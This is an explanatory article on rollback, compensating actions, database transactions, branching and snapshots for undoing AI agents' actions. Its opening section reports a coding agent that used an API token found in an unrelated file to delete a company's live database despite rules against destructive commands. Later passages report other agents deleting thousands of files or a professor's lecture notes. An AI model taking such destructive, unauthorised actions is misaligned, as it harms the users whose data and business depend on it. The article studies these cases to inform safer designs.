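# Undoing what AI agents do: rollback, compensating actions and irreversible effects

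## What it means to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool, reads the result, and uses that to choose the next step. The tools can edit files, change database records, spend money or send messages, so the model's mistakes have effects beyond the text it writes. Undoing an action means restoring things, as nearly as possible, to their state before it. Software engineers have had ways to do this for decades, but they built most of them for databases and for programs whose steps were written in advance. These methods suit agents poorly, as one small company found out in the spring of 2026.

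### Nine seconds in April

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. For that it needed an API token (a string of characters that programs use as a password), and it found one in a file unrelated to the job.

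PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for everything else too, including the volumeDelete command. The system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, according to Crane, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could access was three months old. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell the company whether a newer one existed. By then it was Saturday, and customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were.

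Shortly afterwards, Railway published its own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had found a token with access to the whole account, and that the API had deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo this. The two accounts differ on the backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the command had cascaded to them and made them "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies whether or not a customer sets up backups. Railway recovered all the data, though Abdelwahab does not specify from which copy. Press reports are unreliable on details like these. For example, Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model.

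Whichever account of the backups is right, the command that destroyed the original data could also reach the copies PocketOS was counting on. A backup protects only against failures that can't reach it. Railway's staff had to recover the data by means that the agent's token did not control.

### Where the agent's system ends

A tool call is one request by the agent to run a command, change data or use a service. The runtime is the software between the model and its tools that carries out each tool call. At PocketOS, the runtime was Cursor. A runtime can record and restore some of what it changes, such as the files in a project folder. The system boundary encloses all the state that the runtime can itself record and restore. A change that crosses this boundary is an external effect, such as a sent message, a payment or a call to another company's service.

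Whether an effect is internal or external depends on who can reverse it, and that may not be the owner of the data. PocketOS owned its data, but the data was on Railway's disks, and Cursor could not restore a Railway volume. The deletion was therefore external for Cursor but internal for Railway, which could reverse it when PocketOS could not.

One more term is needed, for timing. A commit is the moment at which a change becomes permanent or visible to others, and dropping a change before that moment is usually cheap. Railway had put the moment in two different places for the same deletion. Someone who deleted a volume on the company's dashboard had 48 hours to think better of it, while a program that sent the request through the API had no time at all. (The API now allows the same 48 hours, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026).)

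After the deletion, PocketOS rolled back only one side of the boundary. While it waited for Railway, it restored its database from a three-month-old backup, but the records at Stripe, its payment processor, stayed current. Customers who had signed up since the backup were missing from the database, yet Stripe was still billing them, and Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. The separation also helped, because PocketOS could reconstruct the lost bookings by hand from payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails, which were all stored outside the deleted volume.

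### Three things that go by the name of undo

Rollback returns the state inside the boundary to exactly what it was at an earlier point. It needs a copy or a log from before the action, stored where the action cannot reach it. Rollback removes any good work done since that point along with the bad, unless someone has kept a separate record of the good work.

Compensation adds a new action that counteracts the earlier one without erasing it, as a refund counteracts a charge. The bank statement then shows both the charge and the refund. Any effect that compensation leaves in place, such as a fee the refund does not cover, is the residue. Compensation also depends on the other party, who has to offer a counteraction and may set a deadline or a price for it.

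Holding an action back is undo only in a loose sense, because the effect never happens. The runtime records what the agent intends to do and waits for approval before carrying it out. In Railway's dashboard, for example, a user can add a service, change a setting or remove a database, and the changes collect in a list for review. None of them takes effect until the user deploys the list, and the user can discard any item before then. Holding actions back causes delay, and an agent whose request is queued has to continue without the response that the real call would have returned.

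These words need strict definitions because vendors tend to promise "undo" without specifying which kind. Abdelwahab describes Railway's philosophy as making every action undoable. That can be true of volumes on Railway's own disks, but not of an email that a customer's program sends from a Railway server, because the email is then in someone else's inbox.

### A trip-booking agent

Suppose a travel company's agent books a trip for a client. It writes an itinerary file, updates a row in the company's database, charges a card $400 for a hotel, and emails the client to confirm. Then someone notices that it booked the wrong week.

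| What the agent did | What undoing it would require |
|---|---|
| Wrote the itinerary file | Restoring the version of the file from before the agent changed it |
| Updated the database row | Cancelling the change before it commits, or restoring the old values afterwards |
| Charged $400 for the hotel | Getting a refund from the hotel, less any cancellation fee |
| Emailed the client | Sending a correction, since the company cannot take back a message the client may have read |

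The file and the row are inside the boundary if the runtime can restore the company's database, but the charge and the email are outside it. If the company rolled back only the file and the row, it would have no record of a trip that the client still expects and that was charged to the card. PocketOS had the same problem with Stripe on a larger scale.

The mistake would have been easier to deal with if the runtime had held the charge and the email until someone compared the dates with the client's request. The wrong week would then have affected nobody outside the company. But the steps depend on one another. If the email must quote the hotel's confirmation number, and the hotel issues that number only on payment, the agent cannot finish the email while the charge is on hold.

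### Why agents need undo more than other programs do

In an ordinary program, a programmer has written every step the program can take, and can pick out the dangerous ones and write a recovery procedure for each. Nobody has such a list for an agent, because the model chooses its next tool call from what it has just read, and the choice may have little to do with the job. No engineer at PocketOS would have prepared for a task in the test environment to delete the live database, because nothing in the task called for deleting anything. According to Abdelwahab, a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift.

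Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. According to Crane, Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both warned against destructive commands, and the agent was running on the most capable model that Anthropic then sold. When asked to explain, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an accusing question. But the deletion itself shows that a rule in a prompt can fail. Crane concluded that the services agents call have to enforce the rules, so that enforcement does not depend on whether the model follows its instructions.

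Speed also makes an agent's actions harder to stop, since nine seconds is hardly enough time for a person to read the command, let alone object to it. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September 2026 on a developer's claim, made in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 files a second. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make matters worse by trying to repair the mistake. The statement offers no measurements for this, and a hosting company whose API had just carried out the deletion has some reason to emphasize the agent's part in it. Still, if the claim is even roughly true, the agent may have taken further actions on top of the wrong one by the time anyone looks, and someone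 has to undo those too.

PocketOS arguably needed better access controls more than it needed undo. Much of what Crane asked for afterwards was of this kind: tokens that work for only one operation or environment, and a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Either would probably have stopped the deletion. But such controls work only if someone has foreseen which call will do the harm, and many jobs require access to the data at risk. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude, while doing this job for William Baude of the University of Chicago, had also deleted a year of lecture notes, all of which were later recovered through the file-storage service Dropbox. An agent cannot renumber pages without permission to change the files they are in. The recovery did not depend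 on anyone having predicted what the agent would do.

### How much research there is

Researchers have done little work on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, collected 435 works relevant to agents that carry information from one task to the next, and labelled each by the operations it dealt with. Retrieving stored information came up in 269 works and writing it in 200. Only 27, about 6 percent, had any mechanism for rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information had gone bad, or what resources it required. Most of the survey's search rounds targeted rollback, deletion and related topics, so a careless search is unlikely to explain the low count.

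The figure of 27 is uncertain. When a second person independently labelled 236 of the works, the two labellers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as involving rollback. Ding and colleagues treat the number as an estimate and note that even if the true number were several times higher, retrieval would still have a much higher count. The survey also focuses on the memory and records that agents keep, rather than on agents in general, and draws mainly on academic papers, so it is less informative about what companies like Railway build into their products.

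The survey also uses the word "rollback" differently, to cover restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished series of steps, and reversing an effect that has already gone out, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues found that reversing outside effects was the rarest of the three. For the travel company, that means there is the least research on the $400 charge and the email, where a mistake is also hardest to fix.

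## Database transactions: undoing writes before they become final

The database change is the easiest of the trip-booking agent's four actions to undo, as long as it has not been committed. Databases have supported this for decades through the transaction, a group of reads and writes that the database handles as one unit. A program opens a transaction, makes its changes, and then either commits them all or rolls them all back.

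Theo Härder and Andreas Reuter coined the acronym ACID for the properties of a transaction in 1983. Suppose booking the hotel means changing two rows: the client's travel budget falls from $2,000 to $1,600, and the booking's status goes from "pending" to "confirmed". Atomicity means the database makes both changes or neither. Consistency means a transaction leaves the database in a state that satisfies its declared rules, so if one rule is that no budget may be negative, a $2,400 booking fails. Isolation means transactions running at the same time do not interfere with one another. Its strongest form, serializability, requires the same outcome as running the transactions one after another in some order. Durability means a committed change survives a crash.

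A booking for the wrong week breaks none of the company's declared rules, so the database will commit it. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking workflows that language models write, is meant to address this problem. The four ACID properties protect a transaction after the system has accepted it, which is enough when a trusted application writes the transaction. For workflows written by a model, the design adds eight properties that apply before acceptance, including the rule that a model may propose changes but not commit them.

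### How a database takes back a write

The two rows may be in different places on the disk, and the power can fail after one has changed and before the other has. Most databases protect against this with write-ahead logging. The log is a file that the database only ever adds to, and a description of each change must reach the log on disk before the change itself reaches the data files. For the hotel booking, the log would look like this:

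| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Transaction 71 begins |
| 2 | Transaction 71, budget: old value 2,000, new value 1,600 |
| 3 | Transaction 71, booking status: old value "pending", new value "confirmed" |
| 4 | Transaction 71 commits |

The database changes the rows in memory first and copies them to the data files later, either before or after the commit. The transaction commits when record 4 reaches the disk.

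Suppose the machine crashes after record 3, when the new budget has reached the data files but the new status has not. The files show a budget of 1,600 and a "pending" booking, so $400 has been deducted for an unconfirmed trip. When the database restarts, it reads the log and finds that transaction 71 began but never committed. It goes through that transaction's records from last to first and writes back the old values, "pending" and then 2,000. Writing an old value twice does no harm, so recovery can start again if the machine crashes partway through. If the crash had come after record 4, the database would instead have written any new values that had not yet reached the files.

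A rollback that a program requests also uses these old values. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, instead keeps the old version of a row beside the new one and ignores any version whose transaction never committed.

A program can also roll back part of a transaction by setting a savepoint, a marker inside the open transaction, and later returning to it. The agent could reduce the budget, set a savepoint, try one room, and return to the savepoint if the room breaks a rule. Returning keeps the changes made before the savepoint but discards everything after it, so the agent cannot keep two alternatives and compare them. Savepoints also disappear when the transaction ends. In *BranchBench*, Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) tried savepoints on five kinds of agent work and found them sufficient for only two, random simulation and fault-finding by replaying old transactions. In both,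 the agent discards each attempt as soon as it has evaluated it.

### What survives a rollback

Rolling back a transaction does not undo every effect inside the database. The clearest example is a sequence, the counter that generates booking numbers. If the agent's transaction takes number 5,018 and then rolls back, the next booking gets 5,019. PostgreSQL works this way so that transactions needing a number don't have to wait for earlier ones to finish. The gap rarely matters unless the agent has already given the client number 5,018.

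Changes to a table's structure can do more damage. In MySQL and Oracle, adding a column also commits any open transaction. If an agent lowers the budget to 1,600, adds a column and then requests a rollback, the budget stays at 1,600. PostgreSQL can roll back most changes of this kind, so whether the same commands are safe depends on the database.

A database can also run procedures called triggers automatically when a row changes. Suppose a trigger on the bookings table calls the hotel's server whenever a status becomes "confirmed". A rollback restores the row, but the hotel has already received the call. The agent's command only asked for a row to be updated, so the runtime could not detect from the command that an effect would cross the system boundary.

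### Ten minutes in one transaction

If the runtime put the agent's whole job into one transaction so that it could roll everything back, the transaction would hold its locks for too long. An agent that takes 20 steps of 30 seconds each needs ten minutes, most of which the model spends generating text. If the agent changes the budget in its first step, the database keeps that row locked for nearly all of the ten minutes, and every other booking against the same budget has to wait. An ordinary transaction holds its locks for milliseconds. A long transaction also forces the database to keep old versions of rows that it would otherwise clear away, as Ang and colleagues point out.

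In this method, called two-phase locking, a transaction locks what it reads and writes and keeps the locks until it commits. The main alternative, optimistic concurrency control, keeps the transaction's writes in a private buffer instead of using locks. At commit, the database checks whether another transaction has since changed what this one read. If so, it discards the buffer and the program starts again. A restart wastes little when the work took milliseconds, but here it would throw away ten minutes of work and the money the company spent on the model's output. If a fraction *p* of attempts meet a conflict, independently of one another, the average job needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts. The job would take 20 minutes on average if half of attempts met a conflict, and 50 minutes if four in five did.

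*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on ten pairs of tasks, half of them office administration and half repairs to a live server cluster. When the two agents ran together with no coordination, only 13 percent of runs ended in a state that could have resulted from running them one after the other, in either order. Locking corrected most of this, but the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run and finished only 4 percent sooner than if they had taken turns. Agents tend to begin by reading widely, so each soon held a read lock on something the other needed to change. With the check at commit, the agents were slower than if they had taken turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for).

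Lyu and colleagues designed every pair to clash, so these figures reflect heavy contention. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found the opposite ranking on other workloads. Conflict checking added about 8 percent to token use on one workload and had no clear overhead elsewhere, while locking used up to 1.6 times the baseline with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Which method uses fewer tokens probably depends on how often the agents collide.

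CoAgent avoids both locking and restarting. When one agent changes a value that another has read, the runtime notifies the second agent, which repairs only the steps that relied on the old value. On the same ten pairs, this was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. The method relies on the model's judgement, and in five of the hundred runs the agent wrongly decided that the notice didn't matter.

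A simpler arrangement keeps the model's thinking outside the transaction. The agent can read and plan for any length of time before the runtime opens a transaction. The runtime then checks that the budget is still 2,000, changes both rows and commits within milliseconds, so nobody has to wait. But if the job consists of several such transactions, a rollback undoes only the one still open.

### Agents that share data

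Short transactions also leave the agent exposed to changes made while the model is generating its output. In a hypothetical example from Khan, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile the client uses another agent to move the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th. Khan uses the term "stale generation" for cases like this, where an agent commits work that relies on a value another agent has since changed. This can happen even when each transaction satisfies all four properties.

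In a lost update, two agents read the same record, each changes a different part of it, and each writes the whole record back, so the later write erases the earlier agent's change without any error message. Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

Khan's catalogue also includes tools that become unavailable after an agent chooses them but before it calls them, and external effects that happen in a different order than the agent intended. The most important entry for undo is the causal cascade, in which an agent builds on a result that is later withdrawn. If a second agent has read the wrong hotel dates and arranged an airport transfer to match, undoing the hotel booking leaves the transfer in place. Isolation prevents this while the hotel booking is uncommitted, because other transactions cannot read it yet.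 After the commit, the system has to track which agents read which results. Khan built a runtime that does this and tested it in 120 sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan. It prevented the cascade in all of them.

It is uncertain how often any of this happens in practice. Khan found stale generation in 1, 35 and 100 percent of sessions on three workloads, but had designed the first and last to give extreme results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of agent teams are failures of concurrency control. They cite a published taxonomy that puts 36.9 percent of such failures under "inter-agent misalignment", which they trace to stale reads and inconsistent data. Khan takes the taxonomy to describe failures of reasoning and coordination, and thinks current benchmarks hardly test shared data. The label seems broad enough to cover both kinds of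 failure, so 36.9 percent is a poor estimate of either. Yang and colleagues have better evidence from a system called CAID, in which a team of coding agents scored 63.3 percent when each had its own copy of the files and 55.5 percent when they shared one. A single agent scored 57.2 percent, slightly better than the team with shared files.

### Branches

A database branch gives an agent its own version of the data without duplicating the whole database. Neon's *Branching*, the documentation of a hosted PostgreSQL service, defines a branch as a copy-on-write clone. The branch initially shares all its data with the parent database, then each stores its own changes without affecting the other. The travel company's agent could work on a branch for ten minutes without locking any rows in the live database. If the week turns out to be wrong, the company deletes the branch.

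In Neon, a branch is a marked position in the write-ahead log from which a separate log continues. Neon reconstructs a page of data by replaying the records that lead to it. Dolt, a database modelled on the version-control program Git, stores its tables as a tree in which each node's identifier is a hash of its contents. A new branch is a new pointer to the root of the tree, and a write copies only the nodes between the changed row and the root. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that branching a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and 314 KB of new storage, while a full copy took 115 seconds and 34 GB.

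Merging a branch's changes into the live table is harder. Gou and colleagues use a three-way merge, which compares the branch and the live table with the version from which both started. If only one side has changed a row, the merge keeps that change. If both have, the rows conflict, and a setting the user chose beforehand determines whether to abort the merge, keep the live row or take the branch's. Two agents that edit different columns of the same row therefore conflict unnecessarily. The merge can also miss a real conflict, which is worse. Suppose the company keeps no running balance and calculates what is left of the client's $2,000 budget by adding up bookings. Two branches each add a booking for $1,200, which is within budget in either branch alone. The bookings are in different rows, so the merge accepts both, and the client is $400 over budget.

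Many products leave merging to the user. Neon has no merge operation, according to Ang and colleagues. In Lakebase, Databricks' database service, a reset overwrites a branch with its parent's current state. Lakebase has no similar operation for updating the parent from a branch, and developers have to carry schema changes back with their usual migration tools.

Agents already use database branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. *How agentic software development will change databases* (Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin) reports that Lakebase projects average about ten branches, and that some chains of branches are more than 500 deep. Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin write for Databricks, which sells Lakebase. Neither publication gives the underlying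 counts.

Ang and colleagues ran five agent workloads on six current systems with a limit of two hours each, and no system completed all five. Neon was about 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching to one, partly because it starts a separate computer for each branch and partly because the tests reached it over a network. Its hosted service allowed only 20 live branches, so a search that needed 1,000 steps stopped making progress after 33. Dolt created branches almost instantly and completed 170 steps of the same search, but its reads became up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated.

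Speed may be the easier problem to solve. In September 2026, Gou and colleagues ran 1,000 agents on separate branches in 400 seconds, on a workload that Dolt could not finish in two hours. Most of the researchers work for the company behind the database they tested. They list merge rules that depend on what the data means, such as the client's budget, as an open problem.

### Restoring a whole database

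After an agent's change to the live database has committed, the old values may still be in the log. Point-in-time restore uses them to return the database to its state at a chosen moment, typically by loading an older copy and replaying the log up to that point. According to its documentation, Neon keeps one day of history by default, which customers on its largest plan can extend to 30 days, and deletes log records older than the retention period.

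Restoring the database affects everyone who uses it. Suppose the agent confirms the wrong week at 10:00, and by the time someone notices at 11:00, other users have entered 300 valid orders. Restoring the database to 9:59 corrects the agent's two rows but also deletes all 300 orders. If a clerk needs three minutes to re-enter each order, the repair takes 15 hours, assuming that someone has a list to work from. In the meantime, customers have confirmations and card receipts for orders that are missing from the database, much like the PocketOS customers whom Stripe kept billing. The repair time has little to do with the size of the mistake. At five orders a minute, each minute of delay in noticing the mistake adds 15 minutes of typing.

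Selective undo reverses one bad change and leaves the rest of the data alone. DoltHub's *Using dolt revert to recover from operational errors* (2022) demonstrates a command that undoes a committed change by adding a new commit, so the history still shows the mistake. Reversing a write after it has committed is a form of compensation.

This works cleanly only if nobody has changed the same rows since. Suppose one of the 300 orders was a $250 train ticket for the same client, which took the budget from 1,600 to 1,350. Writing back the old value of 2,000 would also erase the charge for the ticket. To get the correct figure, 1,750, someone has to know that the agent subtracted 400, and a record of old and new values doesn't show which operation produced the change. Dolt treats overlapping changes as a conflict, and DoltHub's *Revert Now Supports Conflict Resolution* (2026) announced support for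 resolving such conflicts during a revert.

With Neon, the company could also create a branch from 9:59, leave the live database running, and copy the lost values into it by hand. This is much safer than restoring everything, but whoever copies them still has to work out the 1,750.

### Redefining the four properties for agents

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) keeps the four properties but applies them to an agent's whole task, including its model calls, file edits and outside actions. Consistency means that the result satisfies the task and the available evidence, even if the agent takes a different route each time. Isolation extends to prompts and memory, so that a failed attempt does not influence the next one. Durability covers the evidence behind a result as well as the result. Atomicity is weaker than in a database, which undoes every write of a failed transaction, because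 the system can roll back or compensate only the effects that are recoverable.

Their test system, ACID-Agent, divides a task into cycles of exploring, executing and checking, and keeps a cycle's work only if it passes the check. It scored 74.6 percent on 104 data-analysis tasks, against 64.0 for Claude Code running the same model, Qwen3.5. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the lead shrank to 3.2 points, and a task cost about five times as much as with Claude Code. Discarding failed work seems to account for part of the gain. On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when Sun and colleagues let failed steps remain in the agent's files and memory. But the tasks involved analysing data files, not making payments or sending messages, so the experiment did not test the part of the definition that relies on compensation.

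## Snapshots of files, processes and virtual machines

The trip-booking agent's itinerary is an ordinary file, so no database log holds its old contents. To undo a change to it, the runtime needs a snapshot, a saved version of files, memory or a whole machine that it can restore later. Many products call this a checkpoint. The simplest snapshot is a full copy. But an agent that installs software and runs commands can change any of thousands of files, and copying a project directory takes 0.1 to 10 seconds (Dong, Du and colleagues, *DeltaBox*, 2026). If the runtime made a full copy before every step, it would spend most of that time copying files the agent never touches.

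### Files in layers

Copy-on-write delays copying until a program changes something. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes the version in Linux. It combines two directory trees, a lower one that it never changes and an upper one that takes all the writes, and shows them to programs as a single tree. When a program reads a file, the system looks in the upper tree first and then in the lower one. When a program opens a lower file for writing, the system copies that file to the upper tree, and the program changes the copy. Since the system can't remove anything from the lower tree, it handles a deletion by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper tree, which hides the lower file of the same name.

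Suppose the agent starts with three files. It adds the wrong week to the itinerary, deletes an old quote and downloads a map.

| File | Frozen base | Writable layer | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| itinerary.txt | No hotel yet | Copy with the wrong week | The wrong week |
| old-quote.txt | Last year's quote | Deletion marker | No such file |
| client.txt | The client's preferences | Nothing | The client's preferences |
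| map.pdf | Nothing | The new map | The new map |

To roll back, the runtime throws away the writable layer and starts an empty one. The map is gone, and the old itinerary and the quote reappear because they were still in the base. The runtime doesn't have to track which tool or command made each change, since every write to the directory goes to the upper layer. Several agents can work from one base at the same time, as long as each has its own upper layer.

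The main drawback is that Linux copies a whole file even for a small edit, so changing one character of a 2 GB file means copying 2 GB. Some file systems avoid this by letting the copy share its unchanged blocks with the original.

### Processes and whole machines

A running program also has data in memory, open files, and perhaps other programs it has started. A process checkpoint saves these. CRIU, an open-source Linux tool, writes a process's memory and its list of open files to disk, and can later rebuild the process from them. Dong and colleagues report that a CRIU checkpoint takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, even when it saves only what has changed since the last one.

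Linux can duplicate a process much faster with an operation called fork, which also uses copy-on-write. The original and the duplicate share memory until one of them writes to it, and then Linux copies only the page (a small block of memory) that changed. The duplicate takes a few milliseconds to make, but it exists only in memory, so a machine crash destroys it.

Many companies run agents in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run inside real ones. A snapshot of a virtual machine saves everything in its memory, including the operating system, and some systems save its disk as well. This covers far more than a process checkpoint does, but the machine usually has to pause while it is copied. E2B, a company that rents out virtual machines for agents, says that pausing one takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory.

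Some agent software, including the open-source coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands, saves and resets only the project's files and leaves running programs as they were. Restoring only files or only memory can leave the two inconsistent. Suppose a program that the travel agent started at ten o'clock keeps the itinerary in memory and saves it to disk after every change. At five past ten, the agent adds the hotel for the wrong week. If the runtime restores only the ten o'clock files, the hotel disappears from the disk but stays in memory, and the program writes it back the next time it saves. If the runtime restores only the program's memory, the program has no record of the hotel, but the file still lists it. If a command then appends the right hotel to the file, the client ends up with two hotels.

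Restoring the original files, restarting the program and repeating every command up to the chosen point avoids the mismatch without saving the program's memory. Dong and colleagues also measured this method, which took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying the files took 4 percent of that time, and restarting the agent, reloading its data and repeating its earlier actions took the rest. Repeating actions is also unsafe if one of them charged a card.

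### DeltaBox

Dong and colleagues based DeltaBox on the observation that an agent changes very little in one step. In recorded runs of a coding agent searching for software fixes, a step changed on average 12.2 percent of the process's memory and about 0.005 percent of the files. DeltaBox saves only the changes, keeping those to files and memory together as a pair.

DeltaBox starts a checkpoint when the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's next response. At that point the process is idle and has no half-written files. DeltaBox forks the process and keeps the duplicate, frozen, as a template. It also makes the current writable file layer read-only and puts an empty layer on top. In the background, it uses CRIU to write the template's changed memory to disk in case the template is lost.

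Standard Linux overlays can't add a layer in this way. Linux fixes the stack of layers when it attaches the file system, and it can't detach the file system while the agent has files open. Dong and colleagues modified the overlay software to switch layers while a program is running. The system numbers each switch and records which number was current when it last looked up each file. If that number is out of date when a program uses an open file, the system finds the right version in the current layers. If a rollback has removed a file that a program still has open, the program can keep using a private copy, but the file doesn't reappear in the folder.

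To roll back, DeltaBox kills the current process, returns the file system to the layers it recorded at the checkpoint, and forks the template. The new process continues from the instruction right after the checkpoint. The template stays frozen, so the agent can return to the same point again.

A controller lists a checkpoint as restorable only when both the layers and the template are in place, so a failure halfway through can't produce a restorable checkpoint with files from one moment and memory from another. After a rollback, the controller waits until the matching files are in place before sending commands to the restored process.

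The tests used software-repair tasks from SWE-bench, a common benchmark for coding agents. These were the average times, with everything running on the same server:

| System | What it restores | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Agent process and project files | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | Whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
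| Firecracker, saving changes only | Whole virtual machine | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |

DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds never delayed the agent, because the model takes longer than that to respond. If DeltaBox had discarded the template to free memory, it restored the process from disk in 9.29 milliseconds.

DeltaBox is faster partly because it restores less. The other three systems restore an entire machine, and E2B spends most of its 425 milliseconds waiting for the agent inside the machine to respond again. DeltaBox leaves the machine running and replaces one process and its project files. It doesn't restore the operating system or any file outside the project directory, so if the agent changes a system setting during a failed attempt, the change carries over to the next one. The slower systems would undo that change too, which for some jobs is worth waiting half a second.

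Speed matters for agents that search, which try an action, test the result, go back and try another. A search in the tests averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 rollbacks. At the times in the table, E2B would add about 40 seconds to each search and DeltaBox about 0.05 seconds. The travel company would hardly notice the difference if it rolled back one bad booking a week. Snapshots are also useful in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts the same task many times from the same starting point. DeltaBox could start up to 64 copies from one template at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each.

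Keeping many templates uses a lot of memory because each one retains the old version of every page that has since changed. In one long search, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can limit the number of templates and skip the full checkpoint after commands that only read files. Such commands accounted for 77 percent of the checkpoints in a typical run. To return to a skipped point, DeltaBox restores the nearest earlier checkpoint and reruns the read-only commands.

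### Several attempts at once

DeltaBox mostly moves one agent between points in its own history. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system for agents that try several solutions side by side. Each attempt gets a branch, a writable layer over a shared base. The base is read-only while any branch exists.

Suppose three agents each draft an itinerary, and the company will take any draft that fits the client's budget. The first agent to succeed commits its branch. BranchFS applies that branch's deletions to the base, copies its changed files there, and raises a counter that invalidates the other two branches. Those branches started from files that are now out of date, so committing them could overwrite the first agent's work. An agent that fails can abandon its branch without affecting the others. Branches can be nested, and each commits only to its parent.

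BranchFS lets only one branch commit, so it never merges branches and avoids the overspent budget that merging two database branches can produce. This works well when agents make rival attempts at the same job, but poorly when they divide the work. If one agent writes the itinerary and another writes a packing list, the company loses whichever finishes second. The first attempt to succeed also isn't always the best, so the Python library that comes with BranchFS includes a mode that scores all the attempts and commits the one with the highest score.

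Creating a branch in BranchFS took 292 to 317 microseconds, with little difference between directories of 100 and 10,000 files. Committing took 317 microseconds for one kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte. Files were read at 19 percent of normal speed in the basic mode and 82 percent in a mode that bypasses BranchFS for unchanged files. Wang and Zheng argue that this is fast enough, since agents spend most of their time waiting for a model.

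BranchFS isolates only files. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux operation, branch(), that would also separate the attempts' running programs, optionally branch their memory and reliably stop the losing attempts, but they haven't built it. The file isolation also fails if an agent writes through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) whose full path leads outside the branch, because the write changes the real file.

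### What Git leaves behind

Developers can already use Git to return to earlier versions of their files, since git restore or git reset can bring back any version that someone has committed. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works after an agent's mistake. Their system, also called Cordon, runs an agent's whole task as a transaction and applies its file changes to a separate copy first. They scripted five failures, with no model involved, and ran 15 trials in all. Each trial ran a bad step, then a rollback, then a check of whether the job could continue.

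| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |

`git restore` and `git reset` bring back files that Git already tracks. They don't remove files that the agent created and nobody has added to Git, such as build output or a half-finished script, and these made up much of what was left behind. A leftover file can break the next step if, for example, a program loads every file in a folder.

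The clean command fixed most of the trials by deleting untracked files, but it can't distinguish the agent's files from the user's. If an employee had spent the morning on a new price list and not yet added it to Git, cleaning up after the agent would delete it too.

The three remaining failures came from a step that changed file permissions. Git records whether a file is executable but not who may read or write it. If an agent makes a password file readable by everyone on the machine, git reset restores the file's contents but not its original permissions.

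Five scripted failures are too few to show how often Git would fail in practice, and Chen and colleagues chose them to test their own system. But Git's omissions are real, and anyone can reproduce them. When the failed step and the final check are included, Cordon was slower than Git, taking 179 milliseconds per trial compared with 100 to 111, because it does its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong. To save time, Cordon's snapshots also leave out several directories that change often, including those where JavaScript projects keep installed packages and where Git keeps its history.

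### The undo button in coding agents

Most people who use snapshots with an agent do so through a coding tool's undo feature. These features undo less than their names suggest, mainly because of shell commands, the text commands an agent uses to run programs, install packages and move files.

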